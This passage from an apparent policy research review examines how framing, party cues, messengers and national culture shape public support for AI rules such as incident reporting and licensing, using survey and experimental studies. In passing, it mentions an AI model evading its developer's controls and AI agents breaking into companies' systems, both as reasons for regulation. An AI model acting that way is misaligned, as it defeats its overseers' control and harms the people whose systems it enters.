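Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event in March. Soares gave a 13-minute evening talk on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

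Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would destroy or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50 to 70 per cent. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another, which can make a small shift look large. The average rose by about 6 points. Of the 89 respondents, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

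People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of these 15 people, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. This suggests the effect would be smaller among people who had already heard the arguments.

The survey had no comparison group, and the speaker, who heads an institute that warns of these dangers, was its co-author. People who choose to attend such a talk are also unusual, and 93 per cent of them agreed before it began that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some may have raised their answers afterwards because they knew what the speaker hoped to see.

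The question also included an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, so respondents could think about the danger without having any particular law in mind. Solution aversion would predict a smaller rise among individualists if the evening had ended with a call for licensing, but Kestin and Soares did not ask about values or laws.

### The experiment that would answer the question

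None of these studies both measures people's worldviews and randomly assigns them different wordings for a single AI rule. A researcher could run such a study in six steps, using the invented reporting clause from the discussion of how to present each instrument.

1. Measure worldview, party and opinions about AI regulation at least a week before the experiment, so that the questions do not influence how people read the messages.
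2. Give everyone the same complete clause, including the fine, the confidentiality of reports and the expiry date.
3. Let chance decide which explanation each person reads. One presents the rule as leaving companies free to release models without permission. The other presents it as a way for everyone to learn from one company's accident.
4. Give everyone the same article about a real AI incident, and ask how convincing they find it.
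5. Ask separately how dangerous AI is and whether the clause should become law, and check that people remember correctly what it requires.
6. Repeat the questions about danger and support a month later.

The first explanation should suit individualists and the second communitarians. If the groups' support for the rule differs less when each reads the explanation meant for it, framing has brought them closer. If the explanation people read also affects how convincing they find the article, that would support Kahan's account. Coppock would expect the article to worry both groups to about the same degree, whichever explanation they had read.

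The memory check in the fifth step matters because an explanation can win support by misleading people. Suppose communitarians like the rule more after reading the second explanation, but half of them now think the state will publish every report. Their support could disappear when they learn that it won't. Researchers should also make both explanations the same length and have independent readers rate them before the study begins.

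A third group could read the clause with no explanation. Castelo and Ward had no such group, so they could not tell whether one argument had attracted liberals or the other had repelled them. To test solution aversion as well, the researcher would need another version with a different remedy, such as licensing instead of reporting.

### How many people it needs

The experiment has to detect an interaction, which is a difference between two differences. The researcher measures how much better the individualist explanation does than the communitarian one among individualists, measures the same difference among communitarians, and subtracts one from the other.

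If each of the four cells (two worldviews, each with two explanations) has *n* people, and support is measured in standard deviations, each cell's average has a variance of 1/*n*. The interaction combines four averages, so its variance is 4/*n* and its standard error is 2/√*n*. The usual two-sided 5 per cent test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the 80 per cent chance). For an interaction of size *d*, this means *d* = 5.6/√*n*, so the study needs *n* = (5.6/*d*)² people per cell.

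| Interaction, in standard deviations | People per cell | People in all four cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 229 | 916 |
| 0.2 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 0.1 | 3,136 | 12,544 |

The first row uses the effect that Kahan and his colleagues found in the geoengineering experiment, which compared very different remedies. Two descriptions of one reporting rule will probably have a smaller effect. Near the middle of the scale, an interaction of 0.1 could mean that the individualist explanation raises support by four percentage points among individualists and not at all among communitarians. A campaign might care about four points, but detecting them reliably would take about 12,500 people.

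Detecting a simple difference between two messages takes far fewer people. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.2, or 788 for one comparison. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes about four times as many, so an experiment large enough to show that a message works on average can be much too small to show which people it works for.

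The 3,136 figure is a minimum. It assumes that the researcher splits everyone at the middle of the individualism scale. To compare hierarchical individualists with egalitarian communitarians, as Kahan does, the researcher would need to exclude people in the other two corners of his map. If each corner held the same number of people, that would double the number to recruit, to about 6,300. If a quarter of the participants did not return for the questions a month later, even the simple design would need to start with about 4,200. Adding a group that reads no explanation would require 1,568 more people than the original four cells.

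A study needs fewer people if it asks them about regulation before they see the framing, because the researcher can then adjust for differences that existed from the start. If answers about regulation were as stable as the Annenberg respondents' expectations of AI, this adjustment would remove about 41 per cent of the variation, and detecting an interaction of 0.2 would take about 1,850 people instead of 3,136. Using each person's exact worldview score instead of splitting the sample into two halves would reduce the number a little further.

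Samples of this size are feasible. Toscano and Stone's sample of about 6,200, split into four equal cells, could have detected an interaction of 0.14. Brodeur and colleagues paid each participant 75 cents, and at that rate 12,544 people would cost about $9,400 per round of questions, before the recruiting platform's fees. Researchers would have to pay more for a longer questionnaire, and a national probability sample would be much more expensive.

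## When does party conflict override framing?

Most framing experiments describe a rule without telling people where their party stands on it. With real bills, people often learn the parties' positions first, and some learn nothing else. Political scientists use the term "party cue" for a signal from a party or its leader about which side to take. If these cues are strong enough, it may not matter whether an advocate presents incident reporting as public protection or as an alternative to licensing.

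Few American voters have had much reason to take sides on AI. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), only 4 per cent named it as one of the two most important issues facing the country. People with weak opinions can be swayed by arguments, but also by cues from their party, so advocates of AI rules have an interest in explaining those rules before the parties take fixed positions.

### How an AI bill becomes partisan

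Jacobson and colleagues examined AI lawmaking in the American states between 2019 and 2022, when neither party had a settled position on it. They identify four features of a proposal that can set the parties against each other:

- the problem definition, meaning the harm that sponsors say they want to prevent
- the policy tool, such as a notice to consumers, a report to an agency or a formal regulator
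- the stakeholders, meaning the companies, campaign groups and experts who take part
- the established policy field to which sponsors attach the issue, such as policing, insurance or education

Linking an AI bill to an established policy field can bring in that field's old disputes. A bill about secret algorithms raises a fairly new problem, but a bill about racially biased algorithms revives an argument that Democrats and Republicans were already having. An established field also has its own lobbies and habitual party positions. Because AI affects many fields, sponsors have some choice of which one to place a bill in. Jacobson and colleagues call the search for the friendliest field "subsystem shopping".

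To find out where legislators already disagreed, they emailed 7,355 of them in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| I would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Governments should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
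| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

The parties were close on whether AI poses risks in general, but far apart on formal regulation and on uses in policing and defence. Most Republicans still wanted some government role. Fifty-three per cent preferred officials to monitor AI and offer incentives without formal rules, and only 8 per cent preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Licensing would count as formal regulation under almost any description, so a better frame would not remove the disagreement over it.

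Forty-five per cent of legislators supported requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products, with no significant difference between the parties. That is promising for incident and compute reporting, which also require companies to produce information but not to seek permission. But the sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the parties could have differed by up to about 18 percentage points without the gap reaching statistical significance. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is large enough to be real, though its margin of error is about 17 points.

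The response rate was about 2 per cent, and legislators who answer an email about AI may care more about it than their colleagues do. The survey also predates ChatGPT and most of today's lobbying.

### Two hiring laws in Illinois

Votes on actual bills show what legislators did when a proposal had downsides and faced opposition. Jacobson and colleagues studied two laws in Illinois and two in Colorado, as well as Idaho's law on pretrial risk assessment.

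| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 2557 (2019) | Employers must tell job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review video interviews | Support from both parties |
| Illinois HB 53 (2021) | Employers who rely only on AI to choose whom to interview in person must report applicants' race and ethnicity | A small group of Republicans opposed it in each chamber |
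| Colorado SB 169 (2021) | Insurers must test their systems for discrimination and report on them | Party line |
| Colorado SB 113 (2022) | Police and public schools must pause purchases of facial recognition | Support from both parties |

The first Illinois bill left committee without debate or witnesses. On the House floor, Representative Williams, a Democrat, presented notification as uncontroversial and as something any technology should involve. Representative Davidsmeyer, a Republican, checked that the bill only required employers to inform interviewees, and called it a good "personal protection bill".

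Two years later, the proposed amendment required employers to send the state figures on the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and people hired. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water" and pointed out that businesses would need no application, fee or certificate. Others considered even a report with no enforcement an unacceptable burden on small businesses.

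The loss of Republican support suggests that even mild requirements such as reporting duties can divide the parties. However, the amendment changed both the tool, from notifying applicants to reporting to the state, and the problem, from privacy to racial bias. A bill that required reports about privacy failures might have kept its Republican support, or it might have lost the same votes because of the paperwork.

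Some Democrats also had doubts about the milder law. Representative Flowers argued that notifying applicants might not prevent racial discrimination and could give employers an excuse to keep using AI. A sponsor who weakens a reporting rule to keep Republican support may lose some Democrats.

### Insurance and facial recognition in Colorado

The Colorado insurance debate had familiar opposing sides. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for radical changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academic testified. Legislators argued about whether racial discrimination in insurance was a serious problem, whether AI contributed to it, and whether the market or the government should deal with it. Every Republican opposed the bill, although it had no enforcement mechanism.

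The following year's facial recognition bill was stricter, because it stopped public bodies from buying a product. It still won votes from Republicans, including some who had spoken strongly against the insurance bill. Six academics testified, all in favour. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little history of lobbying. The state's association of police chiefs encouraged a pause until there were rules to follow.

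Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the academics, the divisions among users of the technology, and the decision to cover schools as well as police all helped. A simpler explanation is that the insurance law restricted private businesses while the facial recognition law restricted the government, so a Republican who dislikes government power could consistently oppose the first and support the second. The four laws differ in too many ways to tell how much each trigger contributed.

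The study also included only laws that passed. If party conflict stops many AI bills from passing, looking only at the successful ones will make AI policy seem more bipartisan than it is. Utah's HB 286, which failed after the White House attacked it, would not have qualified.

Rules for frontier models avoid some of these triggers. A model that evades its developer's controls is a new problem with no old party dispute behind it, and a law covering a handful of developers affects far fewer businesses than one on hiring or insurance. But Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunity is shrinking as developers' lobbying becomes better organised and legislators move from general principles to stricter tools. The word "safety" may also have become a partisan cue. At the 2025 Paris AI summit, Vice President Vance said he was there to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and the administration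 later renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### What a leader's endorsement is worth

In October 2025, Politico and the polling firm Public First tried to put a monetary value on party cues. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (2025) explains that respondents considered versions of two hypothetical laws that differed only in who endorsed them. Each law would raise or lower the respondent's taxes, so the pollsters could estimate how large a tax rise people would accept for a law their side supported, and how large a tax cut they would need to accept one from the other side.

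According to Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*, the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill he endorsed. WJBC, an Illinois radio station, reports that the figure was only $27 for a bill endorsed by Republican lawmakers but not Trump. Kamala Harris voters would pay $61 a month for a bill with Democratic support, but wanted a tax cut of at least $33 a month to accept one that Trump approved. The difference between the two endorsements was therefore worth at least $94 a month to a Harris voter.

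The 2,051 respondents did not have to pay anything, and it is easier to stay loyal to a party when the money is hypothetical. They also knew little about the laws except their tax effect and who supported them, so it was reasonable to treat an endorsement as information about what else a law contained. The result is still relevant to AI, because most voters will never read an AI bill, and a reporting rule has no obvious effect on their own finances that might give them a reason to question an endorsement.

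In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope separated loyalty from ideology by telling some Republicans that Trump supported the conservative position on an issue and others that he supported the liberal one. They could do this because he had at times expressed support for both. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they thought was his. If opinion on AI works the same way, Republican support for reporting could rise or fall quickly when Trump changes his position.

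More information about a policy may weaken the effect of party cues. John Bullock's *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) found that people who received a description of a policy relied on it at least as much as on party cues. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes newer experiments by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, in which clear policy information made people rely less on party cues. Encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. This is another reason to explain who must report what, instead of asking people to put party aside.

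### Do cues cancel arguments?

A party cue could override a frame in two ways. It could outweigh the frame, so that people consider a good argument but still take their party's position, or it could stop them from considering the argument at all.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested the second possibility in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, using 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues. More than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Trump or Biden in 2020 each gave opinions on five of the issues, according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*. Before each answer, they saw their leader's position, a message arguing against it, both, or neither, chosen at random. For example, some Trump voters read that Trump supported waterboarding suspected terrorists and that a Senate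 report had found such techniques seldom produced reliable information.

The change in support among people who see both the message and the cue is *m* + *c* + *i*, where *m* is the effect of the message alone, *c* is the effect of the cue alone, and *i* is the interaction between them. Suppose the message raises support for a policy by 0.2 points on the seven-point scale and the leader's opposition lowers it by 0.4. If the two effects simply add up, *i* is zero and support falls by 0.2 points among people who see both. If loyalty to the leader makes people ignore the message, *i* is −0.2 and support falls by 0.4 points, the same as with the cue alone.

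Tappin and colleagues found no evidence that cues weakened the messages, which suggests that *i* is close to zero. The pattern was similar across issues and demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reproduced the results in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, and the results also held under several further checks.

So a message about AI reporting can still help after a party leader attacks the rule. But the cues often moved people more than the messages did. In the invented example, a person who hears both sides ends up less favourable than before. "Undiminished" describes how much a message moves people, not whether they end up agreeing with it.

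The experiment was also an easier test for the messages than a real campaign would be. MIT Sloan's *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) notes that the leaders' positions came without the justifications and talking points that partisan media usually supply. A Republican who hears that Trump opposes an AI law will often also hear that the law would help China.

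In an earlier study, *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus gave people stronger and weaker arguments about oil drilling and the legal status of young immigrants. When the researchers described the parties as far apart and internally united, people agreed with their own party even if it made the weaker argument, according to a University of Florida summary. They also became more confident in their opinions, and so less likely to consider alternatives. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, concludes that partisans tend to embrace whatever their leaders tell them to.

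Tappin and colleagues covered many more issues, so their result is the safer guide to the effect of a leader's position alone. The older experiment tested conflict between two united parties. The parties had not reached that point on AI by 2026, since prominent Republicans still disagreed in public about state laws. If each party unites behind an opposing position, the older experiment will become more relevant.

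Cues and information can affect attitudes to vaccination differently. *Endorsements vs. information* reports that Trump's endorsement of a COVID-19 vaccine in October 2020 raised support among Republicans and lowered it among Democrats. The paper also found that facts about how well vaccines and boosters worked increased people's intention to get them by similar amounts across the range from strong Democrats to strong Republicans, which is the parallel movement that Coppock describes. These results suggest that when a rule has no party label yet, advocates risk more than they gain by seeking the endorsement of a famous politician from one side.

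The closest evidence on AI rules comes from Toscano and Stone's experiment on congressional candidates, but it measured willingness to vote for a candidate, not support for a rule. To test how a party cue affects support for an AI rule, a researcher would have to show people the same reporting clause with Trump's support, with his opposition, or with neither, and present each version both with and without an argument for the clause.

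### When opponents use their own frames

An AI rule can also meet resistance from a rival argument that has no party label. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) tested competing arguments in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*. In one experiment, people considered a plan to limit urban growth. Supporters could argue that it would preserve open space or build a sense of community, and opponents could argue that it would raise housing costs or that voters lacked the knowledge to decide. Other people had already rated the open space and housing cost arguments as strong and the other two as weak.

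A strong argument heard alone moved opinion in its own direction, but two strong opposing arguments largely offset each other. A strong argument beat a weak one, and an argument's quality mattered much more than repetition. An advocate for AI rules who has tested only "this protects the public" does not know how much of its effect will remain if people also hear "this will let China win".

The effect of opposing messages depends on when people receive them. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that the messages cancelled each other out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the later message because the effect of the first had faded, but people who had thought carefully about the first message kept their opinions. A campaign for an AI bill might therefore lose a large early lead to opposition advertising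 in the last week before a vote, unless it had also got people to think about what the bill does.

In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) also found that people who heard competing frames chose positions that fitted their underlying values better than people who heard only one side. This is good for democracy but a problem for moral reframing, because an individualist who accepts AI licensing after hearing that it protects free competition may reject it again after an opponent points out that it requires government permission.

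### Republicans against Republicans

Leaders have given voters mixed cues on AI rules. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, stopped him, according to Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026). She said Congress could not block states from protecting "Tennessee creators and precious children" until it passed its own law.

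On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senators agreed less than that margin suggests. A compromise between Blackburn and Cruz had just collapsed, and once the moratorium was certain to fail, even Cruz voted to remove it. The House had already passed a version of the bill that included the moratorium.

Trump then pursued the same aim without Congress. His December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but this one made the president's position clear to Republican legislators.

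Many Republicans still disagreed with Trump. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's efforts to override state laws and pushed unsuccessfully for an AI "bill of rights". After the White House came out against the Utah bill, its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, told Politico he was disappointed that an "unelected federal bureaucrat" was discouraging states from acting. Some people in Trump's movement blamed his adviser David Sacks for a policy they considered too friendly to large technology companies.

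Trump's voters had not adopted his position. In a poll Politico published in May 2026, only 13 per cent of them wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, and about three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out. They were evenly split, at 42 per cent each, on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

Trump voters who identified with the MAGA movement were closer to the White House's position. They split evenly, 42 per cent to 42 per cent, between making AI safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China. Among his other voters, 54 per cent put safety first, even if that meant China developed AI faster. Cues from Trump could explain the difference, because MAGA supporters presumably pay more attention to him. But they may also have held different views before they joined the movement, and a single poll cannot show which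 explanation is right.

In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord under which the companies would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It lets advocates truthfully tell Republicans that the president has endorsed outside checks on AI companies, but not that he has endorsed a legal duty to report incidents. Opponents could cite the same accord as proof that no law is necessary.

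Many Democrats also wanted to delay AI legislation, because they objected to federal safeguards weaker than existing state protections and preferred to see whether they would regain power in November. A month after the elections, Congress had still not settled on a bill.

### Distrust of the messenger

The reason someone gives for opposing an AI bill may not be the real one. Sponsors can test this by changing one thing at a time, and the easiest thing to change is who presents the bill. If opposition falls when someone else presents the same bill, people were reacting at least partly to the original speaker.

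People can reject a speaker's argument for a bill because they disagree with the speaker on an unrelated issue. *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) describes experiments in which people judged an argument for the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, after learning the speaker's view on abortion. People who disagreed with that view became less willing to accept the economic argument. This also happened among political independents, and when the researcher described the speaker as unaffiliated with any party, so people were not simply using the abortion view to infer the speaker's party. The effect occurred only when the same person made both statements.

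A senator known for fighting over abortion or immigration should probably not be the only public advocate for an AI reporting bill, and an organisation that campaigns on several issues could set up a separate group for AI. A coalition of speakers with different views helps only if each audience hears from someone it doesn't already reject.

A message may be more persuasive when it comes from an unexpected speaker. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) played people real speeches by Obama and Trump for and against immigration, and compared them with the same words read by an actor. The leaders changed beliefs more than the actor did when they spoke to members of their own party and said something those members didn't expect. A Republican known for opposing regulation could therefore win more Republican support for an AI rule than a Democrat who supports most regulation.

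The effect on behaviour may be small, though. For *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023) spent $100,000 showing millions of YouTube users a 27-second video of Trump speaking about COVID-19 vaccines. They estimate that the 1,014 counties where the advertisement ran had an average of 103 more vaccinations each, or about 104,000 in total, which would put the cost at less than a dollar per vaccination. But if the advertisement had no effect, a rise this large would still occur by chance nearly 10 per cent of the time, according to the researchers' one-sided test. The usual two-sided test would roughly double that probability.

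AI companies are awkward messengers because their reputations are becoming partisan. The Washington Times (2026) reports that OpenAI's score in the Axios Harris survey of company reputations was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Meta, Nvidia, TikTok and X also had growing gaps, with higher scores among Republicans. Anthropic, which entered the survey in 2026, had a gap of 1 point, even though the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after it refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

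These scores measure what people think of companies, not of rules. A Democrat who dislikes OpenAI may therefore support regulation more strongly but distrust any rule that OpenAI proposes. Republicans who admire the company may see the same rule as unnecessary. As the partisan gaps in these scores grow, a company's endorsement works more like a party cue.

Academics seem less likely to provoke party conflict, at least among legislators. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey, Republicans and Democrats were equally willing to consult academics on AI's ethical and social implications, although Democrats gave them more weight in general. The survey predates the recent fights over AI policy, and an academic who becomes known for taking one side may lose this advantage.

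### Conflict of interest

Changing the speaker will not satisfy someone who expects to lose money. An insurer that has to test its pricing systems bears the same cost whether the law is framed around fairness, transparency or family values. Businesses rarely object on cost alone, and may also appeal to freedom, innovation or competition with China. One test is to offer a company an exemption. If it then stops opposing the bill, its objection was probably about its own costs.

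Business opposition can turn into party opposition. When Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators whom policymakers should listen to on AI, Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. A well-organised industry can therefore give Republican legislators a reason to vote together, as the insurers may have done in Colorado.

But industries can also benefit from regulation. Idaho's bail insurers were better organised than the developers of the tools that threatened their business. Insurers that would have to pay for accidents, and companies whose systems AI agents have broken into, might likewise support an AI incident-reporting bill. The bill's sponsors should check what these allies want in return.

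Political spending can also shape the cues that politicians give voters. Super PACs, political committees that may raise unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates, entered the 2026 campaign on both sides of the AI debate. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. A candidate who accepts such help, or fears being targeted, has a reason to take a position that voters did not ask for.

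This spending can work without mentioning AI. A group can attack an AI bill's sponsor over immigration or taxes, and *Disagreement Spillovers* suggests that voters who dislike the sponsor's other views may then discount the sponsor's case for the bill. A better frame for incident reporting would not address that dislike. Sponsors have more to gain from reducing compliance costs, publicising who pays for the opposition and finding businesses that would benefit from the rule.

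### Disagreement over government power

Some opponents trust the speaker and have no money at stake, but still think the government should not have the power a bill gives it. Only changing the bill or their beliefs can win them over.

One disagreement is about how much power any government should have over AI companies. Republican legislators were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI. This affects all three instruments, because each needs staff to read reports or process licences. A sponsor may promise expert oversight to Democrats and a tiny office to Republicans, but the budget can fund only one of them. The sponsor could offer a fixed number of staff, or let an existing agency do the work.

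The other disagreement is about whether Washington or the states should make the rules. Blackburn, DeSantis and Fiefia all defended state laws against a president of their own party. Their voters seem to care less about this. In the Politico poll, 59 per cent of Trump's voters wanted the federal government to set AI rules and 24 per cent preferred the states, compared with 51 and 27 per cent of Harris's. A frame that appeals to federal leadership could therefore be popular with voters in both camps and still fail in Congress, where the dispute is about which laws would remain in force.

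Legislators can compromise directly on how far federal law should override state law. A federal reporting law could set a minimum and let states require more, or it could override state reporting deadlines but leave state laws on children and fraud in place. Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act took the first approach, but her Republican co-author had not accepted it by November.

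## Does the approach work across countries?

Most experiments on framing have used American participants, whose views on government power often align with one of two parties. Advocates in other countries need to know which of these experiments' results they can rely on. The largest international comparison tested what people want from an AI rule, and smaller studies have looked for cultural reasons why countries differ.

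### Choosing between rules in seven countries

In December 2025 the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features a computer sets at random. Each proposal had three features:

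- its purpose, which was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation
- who would develop it, either government authorities or technology firms
- its level, either national or international

Each person made nine choices between two proposals: three about AI at work, three about policing and three about warfare. A short introduction to each topic described AI's benefits as well as its risks.

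The proposals' features were combined at random, so across about 128,000 choices, safety proposals were no more likely than others to be national or to come from governments. If people chose safety proposals more often, the proposals' purpose must be the reason. A single choice couldn't show this, because someone who prefers a national safety rule to an international innovation rule may care about safety, the nation or both.

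Proposals for safety won about 56 per cent of the time and proposals for innovation about 44, a gap of 12 percentage points. That gap understates the preference for safety, because some pairs offered the same aim twice. The survey software never paired identical proposals, so each proposal had seven possible partners, three of them with the same aim. The aims therefore differed in four-sevenths of the pairs. If *p* is the share of people who chose safety over innovation in those pairs, then 4/7 × (2*p* − 1) = 0.12, and *p* is about 0.6.

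The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large, or roughly 53 per cent against 47 by the same arithmetic. People chose the proposal that came first 56 per cent of the time. Random ordering keeps this habit from distorting the results, but the habit suggests that people made many of their choices without much thought.

The table gives each country's average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7, and its preferences in the experiment.

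| Country | AI requires regulation | Safety over innovation | Government or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Not statistically clear | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Strong | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Strong | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Strong | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Weaker | Firms, slightly | International |
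| South Africa | 5.07 | Weaker | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Modest | No clear preference | International |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on economic growth, and that people turn to private authority where the state is less able to govern complex technology. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results, and seven countries are too few to test them.

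The estimates for some countries are also less precise than one would expect from the sample sizes. Only about 5 per cent of the Indian participants had little education, so the survey company gave some of them up to 17 times the average weight. By a standard approximation, India's 2,060 answers are therefore about as informative as 300 equally weighted ones. In China, the safety preference was statistically significant without the weights and narrowly missed significance with them, so the results do not show that Chinese people are indifferent to safety.

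### Left, right and the missing reasons

Left–right ideology hardly affected these preferences, even the choice between government and firms, where the researchers had predicted a difference. Views of AI mattered more. People who thought it risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly, preferred safety more strongly.

This is encouraging for anyone hoping to keep AI rules out of party politics, but it does not show that American parties agree. The researchers measured ideology by asking about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, not by party. They also pooled all seven countries. If left and right differed by 14 points in the United States and by nothing elsewhere, the pooled difference would be about 2 points, so pooling could nearly hide a gap like those in American polls.

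Social position divided people more than ideology did. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who were highly educated, had a high income and held a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who met none of these criteria. The first group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. Most people who draft AI laws and write campaign messages belong to the first group. If they rely on their own reactions, they may underestimate how much safety appeals to the public and overestimate how much a government regulator does.

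The experiment varied what a rule would do but never justified a rule by appealing to values such as protecting the community, keeping markets open or respecting legitimate authority. The stated purpose, "safety" or "innovation", is the closest thing to a frame because it did not specify any duty. But participants would reasonably assume that a safety rule demands more of companies than an innovation rule does, so their answers reflect both their reaction to the word and their guess about what the law would require.

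The proposals did not mention licences, incident reports or compute thresholds, and none included a cost or a penalty. The most popular combination was a safety rule that governments would develop internationally, and the least popular was an innovation rule that firms would develop nationally. The researchers compare the first to the European Union's approach and the second to the American one. However, choosing between three short labels does not amount to endorsing the AI Act or rejecting American law.

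A later experiment could add a reason to each proposal as a fourth randomly assigned feature. If a reason based on individual freedom raised support for a reporting rule among individualists in Germany and India as well as in the United States, that would be direct evidence that moral reframing works across countries.

### Uncertainty avoidance

Uncertainty avoidance is a common explanation for national differences. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede defined it as how threatened members of a culture feel by ambiguous or unknown situations. He gave each country a score, mostly between 0 and 100, first using surveys of IBM employees from around 1970. If AI is a source of uncertainty, people in high-scoring countries might want stricter rules.

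*Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2024) combines these scores with answers from 7,855 people in a November 2019 European Union survey. They lived in ten countries, whose scores ranged from 23 (Denmark) to 93 (Poland). Asked which of several possible problems with AI worried them, half chose situations where it is unclear who is responsible, 44 per cent discrimination, and 39 per cent having nobody to complain to. When asked how to make sure that developers act ethically, 58 per cent wanted public policy intervention, and 18 per cent thought the industry could deal with the matter itself.

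With other national and personal traits held constant, people in countries with higher uncertainty avoidance scores were more likely to worry about unclear responsibility and about having nobody to complain to. The scores did not predict worry about discrimination. People with any of the three worries were more likely to want government intervention. Wilczek and colleagues conclude that uncertainty avoidance leads to support for state regulation indirectly, through these worries.

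The direct results fit the simple theory poorly. A country's score did not predict support for government regulation once the researchers controlled for other differences, but a higher score was associated with more support for industry self-regulation. Worry about unclear responsibility was associated with support for both. People who dislike ambiguity may want someone to be in charge and not care much whether it is the government or a company.

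The statistical test is also much weaker than is usual with 7,855 answers, because everyone in a country has the same uncertainty avoidance score. The researchers controlled for five types of media system, each containing two of the ten countries, so they could assess uncertainty avoidance only by comparing the two countries within each type.

| Pair | Scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic and Poland | 74 and 93 | 19 |
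| Italy and France | 75 and 86 | 11 |
| Denmark and Sweden | 23 and 29 | 6 |
| Germany and Austria | 65 and 70 | 5 |
| Ireland and the United Kingdom | 35 and 35 | 0 |

The influence of each pair of countries grows with the square of the difference between them. After accounting for the number of people in each country, about two-thirds of the evidence comes from comparing Poles with Czechs. Any other difference between the two countries, such as in recent politics or trust in officials, could produce the same result.

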